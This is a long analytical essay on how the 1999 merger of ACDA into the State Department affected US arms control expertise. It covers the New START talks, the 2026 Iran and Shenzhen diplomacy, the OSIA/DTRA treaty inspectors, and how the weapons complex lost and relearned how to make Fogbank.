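Obama wanted a treaty to replace START, which was due to expire in December 2009. The State Department led the negotiations, and in January 2009 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton chose Rose Gottemoeller as chief negotiator. Gottemoeller had just spent three years running the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow office. According to Brooks, negotiating START had taken nine years and six chief negotiators.

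Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, set the terms for negotiating New START in early April 2009 and signed the treaty on 8 April 2010. The Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Brooks says that presidents or foreign ministers had agreed START's main limits, but Gottemoeller's delegation negotiated New START's itself before the presidents approved them. This is evidence against the view that the State Department had forgotten how to negotiate.

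Much of the knowledge the delegation used came from START. Gottemoeller had been a junior member of the START delegation in 1990 and 1991, according to New Eastern Europe (2021). The former diplomat Steven Pifer recalled at a 2010 panel that he had probably sent her to her first START negotiation when he was her boss at the State Department, according to the transcript in Brookings (2012). Terri Lodge, who helped her build support in the Senate, had done similar work for both treaties that Brooks negotiated.

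But most of the START veterans whom Gottemoeller mentioned to the Senate had carried out the treaty rather than negotiated it. In her June 2010 testimony, *The New START Treaty*, Gottemoeller (2010) said that several members of both delegations had worked on START's implementation and that the American team was "especially rich in experienced inspectors". The two sides therefore began with a much better understanding of each other's forces than their predecessors had. Another benefit, according to Brooks, was that Gottemoeller's delegation had far more Russian speakers than his had in 1991. He says that inspection teams were one of the places where officials learned the language.

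Working from an old treaty also helped. According to the Congressional Research Service, Obama and Medvedev told their negotiators to draw verification measures from experience with START, and they left out missile defences, short-range nuclear weapons and warheads in storage. This made the task much smaller than writing START had been. Brooks warns that the next negotiators will not have this advantage, because Russia will probably insist on discussing missile defence.

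The New START negotiators relied on expertise that the government had built up earlier, but carrying out START had also added to that expertise for fifteen years. Officials who inspected Russian missile bases in 2005, for example, learned things that negotiators would need in 2009. Some of the expertise came from outside ACDA. Gottemoeller learned about START as a State Department official, and had earlier studied Soviet military journals at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In 2009 she led the State Department's verification bureau, which Wulf's group had called heavily overstaffed a year earlier. If Congress had not insisted on protecting that bureau in 2005, Obama might have had fewer specialists to call on.

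#### What had decayed

Brooks still thinks the government's ability to negotiate an arms control treaty had "completely atrophied". He describes himself as a friend of Gottemoeller's and not an impartial observer, but he knows how the earlier system worked. During the START talks, the departments had a settled routine for agreeing on the delegation's instructions. In 2009, he says, the White House did not understand how long it takes to work out an approach and make the Russian and English texts match. It also never gave Gottemoeller the rank of ambassador, although foreign governments treat rank as a sign of whether a negotiator can speak for the president.

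Gottemoeller makes a similar complaint in NTI's *Rose Gottemoeller on her new book, Negotiating the New START Treaty*, saying that the Obama administration did not realise how long the inspection rules would take. She suggested that the presidents sign the treaty first and leave the technical annexes for later, but the White House refused.

Poor preparation may have slowed the delegation, but it was not the only cause of delay. Gottemoeller told the Carnegie Council (2021) that she had about eight months to negotiate, from April to December 2009. She had heard that in November Putin, then prime minister, walked into a meeting of Russia's security council and crossed out item after item on a list of decisions about the treaty. Some weeks later he attacked the talks in a speech in Vladivostok. Russian news agencies took the story down overnight, and she believes Medvedev had overruled him.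 In January, Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went to Moscow and helped get the talks moving again.

Brooks's evidence also points mainly to causes other than the merger. Most of his examples concern the White House staff, who would have been just as inexperienced if ACDA had survived. He says the process of agreeing instructions among the departments worked well, largely because its chair, Lynn Rusten, was so capable, and the departments had few serious disagreements. The United States had not negotiated a detailed nuclear treaty with Russia since 1993, and sixteen years without practice would have weakened any organisation. The State Department made matters worse midway through that period by cutting most of the staff for strategic arms talks with Russia.

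Expertise also mattered in the Senate. Mullen thought the support of Colin Powell, the former secretary of state, would help across the country. Powell questioned Gottemoeller for half an hour about the treaty's technical limits and verification before he agreed to support it. Senators sent hundreds of written questions, any of which might decide a vote, and officials had to answer them. Kennedy reports that critics complained Obama also had to accept a more expensive programme of new nuclear weapons to win Republican support.

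#### After the treaty

For a time, arms control work at the State Department was attractive again. In December 2010, The Foreign Service Journal (2010) told diplomats that arms control was "quite exciting once again" and offered good career opportunities. But a year later, the department had to bring back a retired diplomat, John Ordway, to lead the American side of the commission that handled problems in implementing New START. By 2021, Kennedy found that the Foreign Service had almost no career path left in the bureau responsible for arms control.

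Gottemoeller was more optimistic. She told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that people who had worked for her were moving into senior posts and that the subject was in good hands. But she said work on the next treaty had to start at once for it to be ready by 2026. The United States wanted to limit warheads directly, and neither it nor Russia had ever tried the inspections this would require. Inspectors would have to count warheads without learning how they were made. The Biden administration was already holding strategic stability talks with Russia when she spoke, but they ended with the invasion of Ukraine, before treaty negotiations had begun.

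### Specialists in the talks of 2025 and 2026

There is direct evidence that specialists were missing from the talks with Iran. Two property developers led the American side: Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Fortune (2026) reported in April that their delegation had no nuclear technical expert. It also cited a report, based on Iranian sources, that Iran's foreign minister had several times explained to Witkoff the difference between a reactor and an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the uranium that can fuel a reactor or, at higher levels, a bomb.

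*U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) examines two briefings Witkoff gave reporters after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Kelsey Davenport works for the Arms Control Association, which opposed the attack, but she had recordings and transcripts and compared his claims with inspectors' published reports. Witkoff said Iran was using a research reactor in Tehran to hide a stockpile of uranium for weapons. Inspectors had publicly reported this fuel, about 45 kilograms enriched to 20 percent, which was too little for a bomb. Iran would also have had to convert it back into gas before enriching it further, and Israel had destroyed the plant that could do this.

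The mistake affected how Witkoff judged Iran's offer. Two days before the attack, Iran proposed to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it to fuel research reactors, without stockpiling enriched gas. Witkoff dismissed this because he thought the Tehran reactor was a deception. He objected that Iran wanted to enrich to 20 percent, more than five times the limit in the 2015 nuclear agreement, but he seems to have overlooked the effect of not keeping a stockpile. Davenport thinks the offer was too weak to be a good agreement, but that a specialist would have treated it as an opening bid.

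It is much less likely that a specialist would have prevented the war. Davenport believes Trump had probably decided to attack before the last round of talks ended. Witkoff's reports may have encouraged him, since they gave him a worse account of his options than an expert would have. This is the kind of failure we would expect if the merger had weakened US arms control, but the merger did not cause it. Wendy Sherman, a State Department official, led the American side in the talks that produced the 2015 agreement, with advice from nuclear physicists and career diplomats, according to The Irish Times (2026). The government assembled that team more than a decade after ACDA closed. In 2026 the administration chose not to include nuclear experts, Responsible Statecraft reported.

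Witkoff and Kushner also handled Russia. On 17 February they met the Iranians in Geneva in the morning and the Russians in the afternoon. Earlier that month they had led talks on Ukraine in Abu Dhabi, where the US and Russia also discussed New START's expiry. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said afterwards that both sides wanted to start arms talks soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The only concrete result was an agreement to restore high-level contacts between the two militaries. Crane's *US and Russia agree to restart military-to-military talks* reported that General Alexus Grynkewich, the American commander in Europe, took part in the discussions, so in this case an official who would have to carry out the agreement was present.

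The State Department held its own meetings later in February, with the Russians and then the Chinese, about a nuclear treaty among several countries. No negotiations had followed by December. New START had expired seven months after the State Department's layoffs. Trump had written at the time that "our Nuclear Experts" should work on a new treaty, according to The Cipher Brief's *After New START* (2026).

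#### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their statement did not say how to limit arsenals or manage the risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The article noted a possible opening for negotiations because Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts first.

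Neither that article nor the European Council on Foreign Relations' analysis names any arms control specialist who helped prepare the summit or attended it. Some preparation did take place. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments had discussed committing to restrict the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals, but the Arms Control Association's account of the joint statement mentions no such commitment. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to say a formal dialogue was beginning, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported.

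The summit is the best recent test of whether the United States prepares well, because Trump had wanted such talks for years. By the time Khrushchev was ready to accept a limited test ban in 1963, ACDA had a draft treaty. In 2026 the three presidents could have considered some modest proposals. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that all three countries warn one another before launching missiles. Russia already has such agreements with each of the other two, and China voluntarily warned the United States before two recent missile tests. China could also set up a crisis communications centre like those in Washington and Moscow.

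People outside the government had offered useful advice too. In early February Gottemoeller told a Senate committee that China seemed willing to discuss nuclear risks but not limits, which is close to what Xi agreed to nine months later. She also recommended separate talks with Russia and China instead of three-way negotiations. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball argues that the three leaders still need to tell their diplomats and experts to develop serious proposals. The State Department may have prepared some that the presidents did not use. If it did not, the 2025 layoffs are a more likely reason than the 1999 merger.

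### How much to attribute to the merger

The United States would very likely have lost the same treaties if ACDA had survived. The Senate would still have rejected the test ban, Bush would still have wanted missile defences, and Russia would still have built its banned missile. This judgment is weakest on the Moscow Treaty, where an independent agency might have persuaded Congress or the president to ask for more verification.

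The merger probably contributed to the loss of specialists in 2005 and 2006. Once they worked for the State Department, its managers could abolish their offices and senior posts in a reorganisation. Those managers would have had no authority over the staff of a separate ACDA. A separate agency could still have faced cuts, though, as ACDA did when its budget shrank in the 1990s. If ACDA had survived with its staff intact, Gottemoeller would probably have started with a larger team and a better routine for getting support from Washington. She might have finished the treaty a few months earlier, but its terms would probably have been much the same.

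There is less evidence that presidents received fewer options. The president lost the ACDA director's separate advice, so some proposals may never have reached the White House, but the record from 1999 to 2026 contains no clear example of one that a president would have accepted. There is also little evidence that regional diplomacy overrode arms control more often after the merger. The clearest cases, over Taiwan and Ukraine, involved conflicts so serious that the president would have had to decide them with or without a separate ACDA.

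The merger matters even less for the losses of 2025 and 2026. It placed the specialists in a department the administration wanted to shrink, but independence would not have protected them from a president who wanted fewer of them. In July 2025 the same administration ended AID's operations and moved its remaining work into the State Department, although AID was the one agency that had escaped Helms's plan in 1999.

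## What happened to the treaty inspectors?

The Pentagon's treaty inspectors went through their own merger six months before ACDA closed, and they seem to have fared better than ACDA's specialists. Treaties required the United States to receive Russian inspectors and gave it the right to inspect Russian forces, so the work continued even under presidents with little interest in new agreements. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed.

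### The On-Site Inspection Agency

The 1961 Act gave ACDA the job of running inspections, but ACDA had never run any. When Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, the United States had no organisation that could carry out the inspections the treaty required. Reagan gave the job to the Defense Department on 15 January 1988. The department established the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) eleven days later, according to an official account, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997).

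The Pentagon was a practical choice because the sites where Americans would escort Soviet inspectors belonged to the Defense Department or its contractors, as the U.S. Congress later noted. The State Department kept some influence because the secretary of state had to agree to the choice of director. An executive committee of senior defence officials passed instructions from the interagency process to OSIA, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. OSIA therefore carried out policies that others had settled, while ACDA had to argue for its policies against much larger departments.

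OSIA's first 40 people started work on 8 February 1988. Some of the officers had served in the units that operated the American missiles the treaty would abolish. Others had been military attachés in the Soviet Union or members of the US liaison mission in Berlin, and a few had helped with the final negotiations. The first team chiefs spoke Russian and had commanded small units, and they helped test and interview candidates for the rest of their teams. After practising with mock inspections in the United States and Europe, OSIA carried out its first real inspection at Rechitsa, in Soviet Belarus, on 1 July. The preparation had taken less than five months, probably because the armed forces already employed people who had spent years studying Soviet forces.

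The INF Treaty covered 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history, has a chapter on each of five kinds of inspection. Baseline inspections checked each side's declared inventory, elimination inspections observed the destruction of missiles, and closeout inspections confirmed that a site no longer had treaty-limited weapons. A fourth kind allowed teams to visit at short notice. Under the fifth, continuous portal monitoring, American inspectors stayed at a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Utah.

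By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspections continued for another ten years to make sure that neither side rebuilt them.

### Growth with each treaty

In May 1990 President Bush told OSIA to prepare for several more treaties before any of them had taken effect. The largest addition was the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, which capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft that each country could keep in Europe. The treaty had six official languages, so OSIA needed more linguists as well as more inspectors. OSIA's European staff grew from 20 to 120, and they held about 100 mock inspections before the treaty came into force.

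| Date | OSIA staff | Main new work around that time |
|---|---|---|
| February 1988 | 40 | INF Treaty |
| End of 1990 | 241 | Preparing for CFE, START, nuclear test and chemical weapons agreements |
| End of 1991 | 517 | Mock CFE inspections, support for UN inspectors in Iraq |
| 1992 | Over 600 | CFE inspections, Open Skies flights |
| 1994 | 760 | Preparing to carry out START |
| End of 1996 | Over 840 | START inspections, arms control in Bosnia |

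(The 1994 figure comes from Harahan, in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, and the others from Willford.)

OSIA more than tripled in size while ACDA was fighting for its existence. It also took on work that had little to do with treaties. In February 1992, 38 of its people helped distribute over 2,200 tons of food and medicine in 25 cities of the former Soviet Union. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chose OSIA for the work because it had many Russian linguists and knew the country from its inspections.

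### How an inspection works

Before a New START inspection, the inspecting team planned its visit using the detailed data that the two countries regularly exchanged on their forces. *New START Inspection & Escort 101*, a set of briefing slides from OSIA's successor, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, outlines the stages that followed.

1. **Notice.** The inspecting country announced that a team was coming. When ten Russian inspectors visited Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota on 23 August 2011, the base had 24 hours' notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.
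2. **Point of entry.** American teams set out from Darmstadt in Germany or Yokota Air Base in Japan and entered Russia at an agreed airport, such as Ulan-Ude in the east. Russian teams named the site they wanted to see only after they had landed in the United States, which left the base little time to hide anything.
3. **Escort.** The host country's escorts took the team to the site and stayed with it. They had to show inspectors everything the treaty entitled them to see, enforce the safety and security rules, and protect other secrets.
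4. **Count.** The team compared what it found with the declared data. One of the slides shows a cover for a submarine missile's warheads. Covers like this let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design.
5. **Report.** The two team chiefs signed a factual account of what had happened on site. Officials in Washington then judged whether the other country was keeping the treaty.

An inspection team's chief had to know the treaty text well enough to settle a dispute on the spot, in another language, without giving up a right or offending the hosts. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency kept its own interpreters and certified them only after a rigorous hiring process and a training course. McNicol, a member of the agency's staff, attributed much of the treaty's success to trust between the two sides, which grew when inspectors' findings matched the data.

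Sometimes the treaty text caused a dispute that inspectors could not settle. In 1992 Ukraine declared that its factory at Pavlohrad had stopped making SS-24 missiles. Its government read START as requiring any American monitors there to leave by 31 May 1995, while the United States claimed the right to a full year of monitoring. In January 1995 OSIA set up a monitoring post with more than 140,000 pounds of equipment and supplies, flown in from Germany. After negotiations that included a presidential summit, Clinton agreed to close the post by Ukraine's deadline in return for occasional inspections of the factory, and OSIA's staff had to pack everything and take it home.

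### The merger of October 1998

The Defense Department merged OSIA into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) on 1 October 1998, three weeks before Clinton signed the law that closed ACDA. DTRA also absorbed the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which worked on nuclear weapons and their effects, and the Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviewed exports of military technology. The merger was recommended in the Defense Reform Initiative, Secretary of Defense William Cohen's 1997 plan to streamline his department. Myers (1998) reported in the Associated Press article *Pentagon Launches New Nuke Agency* that Cohen wanted to cut a workforce of 130,000 by a fifth in five years, but that this merger seemed unlikely to eliminate any jobs.

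Cohen justified the new agency by saying that at least 25 countries were developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or the means to deliver them, and that the United States had to confront these new threats "in places like Baghdad", according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Threat Reduction Agency Created* (1998). The inspectors therefore faced a risk like the one Keeny saw for ACDA's specialists, that their new managers would care more about something else.

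The inspectors had some advantages over ACDA's staff, though. They already worked for the Defense Department, so they did not have to move to an organisation with a different career system. They probably made up a large part of DTRA, which started with about 2,100 people, since OSIA had had more than 840 at the end of 1996. DTRA also carried out operations and technical work, as OSIA had. ACDA's 250 people joined a department of diplomats, most of whom did not work on arms control.

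### Did treaty obligations protect them?

The inspectors still had their expertise more than a decade after the merger, and Gottemoeller's New START delegation included many experienced inspectors. In 2011, after the gap between START and New START, DTRA's inspectors trained for several months and said they were ready to resume. DTRA's director, Kenneth Myers, said New START would need fewer inspections than earlier treaties, partly because his inspectors already knew the Russian systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ready to START Inspections*.

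In 2005 and 2006, the State Department cut most of its staff for strategic arms talks with Russia, while START still required DTRA to send teams to Russian bases and escort Russian teams at American ones. No treaty required the State Department to keep people ready to negotiate the next agreement, so it could treat them as surplus.

Inspection counts show how much work the treaties created. The INF figures below come from an undated count by the Federation of American Scientists and exclude continuous monitoring. The New START limit comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START on the Ropes*, and the other figures are Willford's.

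| Treaty and period | Inspections by the United States | Inspections of US sites or forces |
|---|---|---|
| INF, from July 1988 | 452 | 270 |
| CFE, first 120 days, 1992 | 44 | 23 |
| CFE, to November 1996 | Over 273 | Over 70 |
| START, March to June 1995 | 73 | 36 |
| New START, maximum per year | 18 | 18 |

The number of inspections fell sharply between START's first months and New START because of the treaties' terms, not the merger. During START's baseline period, inspectors had to visit almost every declared site within 120 days, and New START later combined several earlier types of inspection into two.

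Staff and budget figures are less useful for judging the merger, because the published totals after 1998 cover all of DTRA and Harahan's history lists OSIA's budgets only up to 1991. The inspectors could have lost many colleagues after the merger without these figures showing it, although their readiness in 2011 suggests that they kept enough.

Treaty obligations may not be the whole explanation. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want good escorts, since Russian officers were inspecting its missile bases. From 1992 OSIA also advised defence contractors on preparing for foreign inspectors without exposing secrets that no treaty required them to show. Base commanders and companies would have noticed at once if OSIA's work had declined, while few people outside ACDA depended on ACDA's advice in the same way.

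OSIA was also used to replacing people. Its first three directors each stayed between two and three years, and it held five rounds of mock inspections before START took effect. An organisation that constantly trains newcomers is harmed less by losing veterans than one whose knowledge depends on a few people staying for decades.

### After March 2020

American inspectors had already lost their INF work in 2001, when the 13 years of inspections allowed by the treaty ended. They lost the Open Skies flights in November 2020, when the United States left that treaty.

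After the pause in New START inspections, Russia refused to let them resume. Worthy News' *US accuses Russia of non-compliance with major nuclear arms control treaty* quotes a State Department spokesperson saying that Russia was breaking its obligation to allow inspections, and that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming to the United States. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, leaving what Albertson called a "hollow shell". The treaty expired three years later.

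Until New START expired in February 2026, it gave DTRA a reason to keep inspectors ready, even though they had no inspections to carry out. By the end of that year, Americans had not carried out a New START inspection in Russia for more than six and a half years. If inspectors' assignments last about as long as those of OSIA's first directors, most of the military officers who carried out the last inspections have probably moved to other jobs.

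### What the inspectors do now

The inspectors belong to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate, which also trains foreign governments to detect and stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The agency's public description of this work, *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate*, does not say how many inspectors there are. In July 2026, five months after New START expired, it still described inspections under that treaty as current, so an agreement's presence on its list does not prove that inspectors are working on it.

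| Agreement | The inspectors' role | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Escort international inspectors at declared US military sites | In force |
| Vienna Document | Visit other countries' forces in Europe and assist when others visit US forces | In force, with limited Russian cooperation |
| Dayton peace accords | Support arms control in the former Yugoslavia | Still listed |
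| Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement | Monitor closed Russian reactors and stored plutonium, and escort Russian monitors | Still listed; current activity unclear |
| CFE Treaty | Inspect forces in Europe and escort visitors | Russia left in 2023 and the US suspended its participation |
| New START | Inspect Russian nuclear forces and escort Russian teams | Expired |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most secure of these, but it mainly gives the Americans practice in hosting inspections. Albertson warns that the agreements on chemical and biological weapons will be the next to disappear unless arms control specialists change their approach. The Vienna Document, under which European and North American countries exchange information about their armed forces, is closer to the inspectors' old work, but Albertson cites a 2023 report that Russia had refused to take part in its annual data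 exchange.

DTRA has kept at least some of the supporting equipment. According to its *Notice of Intent for Sole Source Extension*, the agency planned to add eleven weeks, from 15 June to 31 August 2026, to a contract for running its Arms Control Enterprise System. The system was therefore still in use four months after New START expired. The short extension could mean that the agency was unsure how long it would need the system, or only that it was waiting to sign a new contract.

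Exercises now replace some of the missing inspections. On 18 and 19 November 2025, DTRA staff practised for a Vienna Document visit at Lakenheath, an air base in England that American forces use. *USAF hosts DTRA delegates for the Vienna Document* (Talley, 2025) describes how a "red team" played foreign evaluators and a "blue team" escorted them. The visitors saw two kinds of fighter aircraft, a demonstration of weapons loading, and a 3D printing workshop.

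This is useful practice for escorts, who must answer questions politely without revealing too much, but less so for people who may have to inspect a Russian missile base, because the role-players and their hosts were on the same side and the site was American. OSIA also relied on mock inspections in 1988, but many of its first inspectors had already lived in the Soviet Union or watched its forces at close range, and within months they were inspecting real Soviet bases, where they could test what they had practised.

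## How did the weapons complex forget how to make a material it had made before?

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records, closed the plant in the 1990s, and let almost all the experienced staff leave. Restarting production took about eight years. In the process, scientists learned that even the original workers had not known one of the reasons their method worked.

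Treaties kept the Pentagon's inspectors in regular practice for three decades, but the people who made Fogbank had nothing similar to keep them working after the United States stopped building new warheads.

### The plant and its closure

The government does not disclose what Fogbank is or what it does. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) gives the fullest public account of how the weapons complex lost and regained the ability to make it. The report is the unclassified version of an audit of two programmes to refurbish old weapons. The Department of Energy made Fogbank in the 1980s and later needed more for the W76, a warhead that the Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles.

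The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that now runs the weapons complex, published its own account in August 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces it. According to NNSA, the decision to stop production and dismantle the plant came in the early 1990s. By then the department had finished making the W88, another submarine warhead, and nobody was planning to refurbish the W76.

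The assumptions that had made closing the plant reasonable soon stopped being true. The United States ended nuclear testing in 1992, so it could no longer replace old warheads with new, untested designs. In January 1996 the department began a programme to keep existing warheads in service for another 20 to 30 years. It now depended on old materials, but it had given up the means to make one of them, Fogbank. Only a pilot plant for small test quantities remained at Y-12, the Tennessee weapons plant that had produced it.

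### A restart that ran late

When NNSA began preparing to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it knew Fogbank was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to spend two years relearning the process, experiment at the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make in case both failed. GAO found that it did none of this properly.

The new plant was due to open in March 2005, and the schedule left no room for delay. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, so the people building it had little recent experience either. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. It also disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied, and late in the project NNSA told it to follow stricter ones. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because a separate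 office controlled the construction. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time available to relearn how to make the material.

NNSA used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other warheads. It paid for more work there in 2004, when it realized the new plant would be late. Staff learned that certain techniques had a large effect on quality, but they did less work than NNSA had planned.

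NNSA considered a substitute for Fogbank in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Computer models also could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. But in its review of an earlier refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, NNSA had called the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" often wrong.

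In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the design laboratories and the production plants, but they could not fix the problems in time. NNSA completed the first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year late.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby. (Some later accounts give a total of $92 million because they count the $23 million twice.) Part of the standby money kept Pantex's technicians in practice while they waited for work, which nobody had done for the Fogbank workers in the 1990s.

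The Navy had planned to start putting refurbished warheads on its submarines in April 2008. It had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads instead, and it moved the start to April 2009. That date may have slipped too. A June 2009 blog post by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public*, relayed a newspaper report that NNSA had not yet delivered any of the refurbished warheads.

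### What the original workers had not known

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the W76's nuclear components, described the recovery in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. According to the article, as quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, most of the people who had run the original process "were no longer available". Their successors reconstructed the process from historical records and built a plant that met modern health and safety requirements.

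The workers trying to make the material again believed they were repeating the old process, but the product was faulty. Investigators eventually found that the new process removed an impurity the material required. The old process had left it in, and the original workers had not known that it mattered.

In 2000 the weapons complex was missing some knowledge it had once had, such as the techniques that affected quality. Experienced workers probably knew these from practice, and their successors had to rediscover them at the pilot plant. Fuller records, or long interviews with staff before they retired, might have saved some of this knowledge. But the complex had never known what the impurity did, so no record could have explained it. A retired worker brought back to help might still have noticed sooner that something was wrong.

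Workers at a running plant can keep making good material without knowing why the process works, because they repeat the same conditions each time. If a manager changes one step and the next batch is bad, the cause is fairly obvious. A restart changes the staff, the building and the safety rules at once, so a bad batch could have many causes. If a plant can't be kept open, the best protection is probably to study why its process works before it closes, and to keep samples of the product for comparison.

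In its 2009 statement, NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything and said it had faced the usual difficulties of starting to make a complex material, complicated by the loss of experienced staff. The denial was true in a narrow sense, because NNSA still had a recipe, but the recipe did not work in the new plant. Los Alamos titled its own article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", and NNSA had told GAO in December 2008 that it generally agreed with the audit.

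Forgetting made Fogbank hard to produce, but GAO also blamed management. Because of poor planning, the new plant opened a year late. The first warhead was also finished a year late, and GAO thought the two delays matched almost exactly. If the plant had opened on time, staff would probably have made the same faulty batches, but a year earlier, which would have left them time to relearn the process.

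NukeWatch, a group that favours disarmament, recalls in its post *Curating the Stockpile* that people used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, on the grounds that the old ones depended on vanished materials and skills. The group instead concluded from the material's recovery that existing programmes could keep old warheads reliable if managers gave the problem some attention. The recovery supports that view for one material, but it does not show how many similar losses remain undiscovered.

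The same audit describes a second case, in which NNSA was luckier. To refurbish the B61 bomb, it planned to reuse a plastic from the original weapons. When tests suggested that the plastic would not work in all conditions, NNSA spent $11 million on a replacement but could not make one that met the requirements. The military then dropped a requirement dating from the 1960s, which made the original plastic acceptable again. NNSA no longer manufactured it, but could recover a limited supply from other B61s it was dismantling.

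### Does weapons knowledge decay without practice?

Five years before the restart began, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that something like this could happen to nuclear weapons in general. In their view, designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which designers cannot fully write down. If designers stop working and train no successors, that knowledge is lost. A country that later wanted the bomb back would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it. In that qualified sense, they argued, people could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

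Their evidence came from the history of the bomb and from designers' recollections. The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be the main difficulty, and thought turning it into a weapon would be simple. In a summary of the argument for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. Britain and the Soviet Union later took longer than the Americans had to build a similar bomb, although Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and the Soviet Union had spies there.

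The comparison between countries is less persuasive than the designers' recollections. Britain and the Soviet Union also had to produce their own plutonium, which takes years however good the designers are. And people rebuilding the bomb today would know from the start that it can work, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not. A government commission with access to the laboratories later reached a view similar to the designers'. It reported wide agreement that a new designer needs five or more years alongside experienced ones before working independently.

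Another objection is that the laboratories did not stop practising when testing ended. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who has studied how weapons scientists learn their trade, calls the years since then the "virtual" period. Designers had demanding new work, such as adapting old computer codes to far more powerful machines. It is less clear whether this work keeps their judgement as good as it was, because simulations depend partly on the designers' own assumptions, which a nuclear test could show to be wrong.

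Fogbank supports the idea that knowledge decays without practice, though it involved manufacturing knowledge and MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mainly about design. Y-12 and Los Alamos had to do what can fairly be called "reinvention". But they succeeded, and the $69 million was only about 2 percent of the W76 programme's expected cost, which NNSA put at $3.1 billion in 2009. They also had working laboratories, a pilot plant and thousands of existing warheads, which a country that had given up its weapons would not have. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

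### The Chiles Commission

Congress was worried about weapons skills well before Fogbank's problems became public. In its defence law for fiscal year 1997, it created the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, retired admiral Henry Chiles. The commission reported on 1 March 1999, a month before ACDA closed.

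Its eight members visited the laboratories, the production plants and the Nevada test site. They held about 75 focus groups with more than 1,000 people and spoke privately with at least 100. They also sent a survey to 10,700 people in the programme and received 5,733 replies, so they had unusually good evidence about what the workforce thought.

They found an ageing workforce. More than 34 percent of the scientists, engineers and technicians in the weapons programme were over 50, compared with slightly more than 20 percent of scientists and engineers nationally. At Los Alamos and Livermore, the other warhead design laboratory, more than 60 percent of nuclear designers were between 50 and 65. Each successor needed at least five years of training from experienced staff, so the laboratories had to start hiring soon.

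The cause was how managers cut staff after the Cold War. The complex had lost about 23 percent of its workforce since 1993, mostly by hiring very few people and offering older workers incentives to retire early. This spared the remaining staff but left few younger people to learn from those leaving. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions while more than 400 left. The weapons programme at Y-12 hired 60 people and lost over 1,200. The Fogbank plant was closed during these years, so a worker with production experience would have had few younger colleagues to teach.

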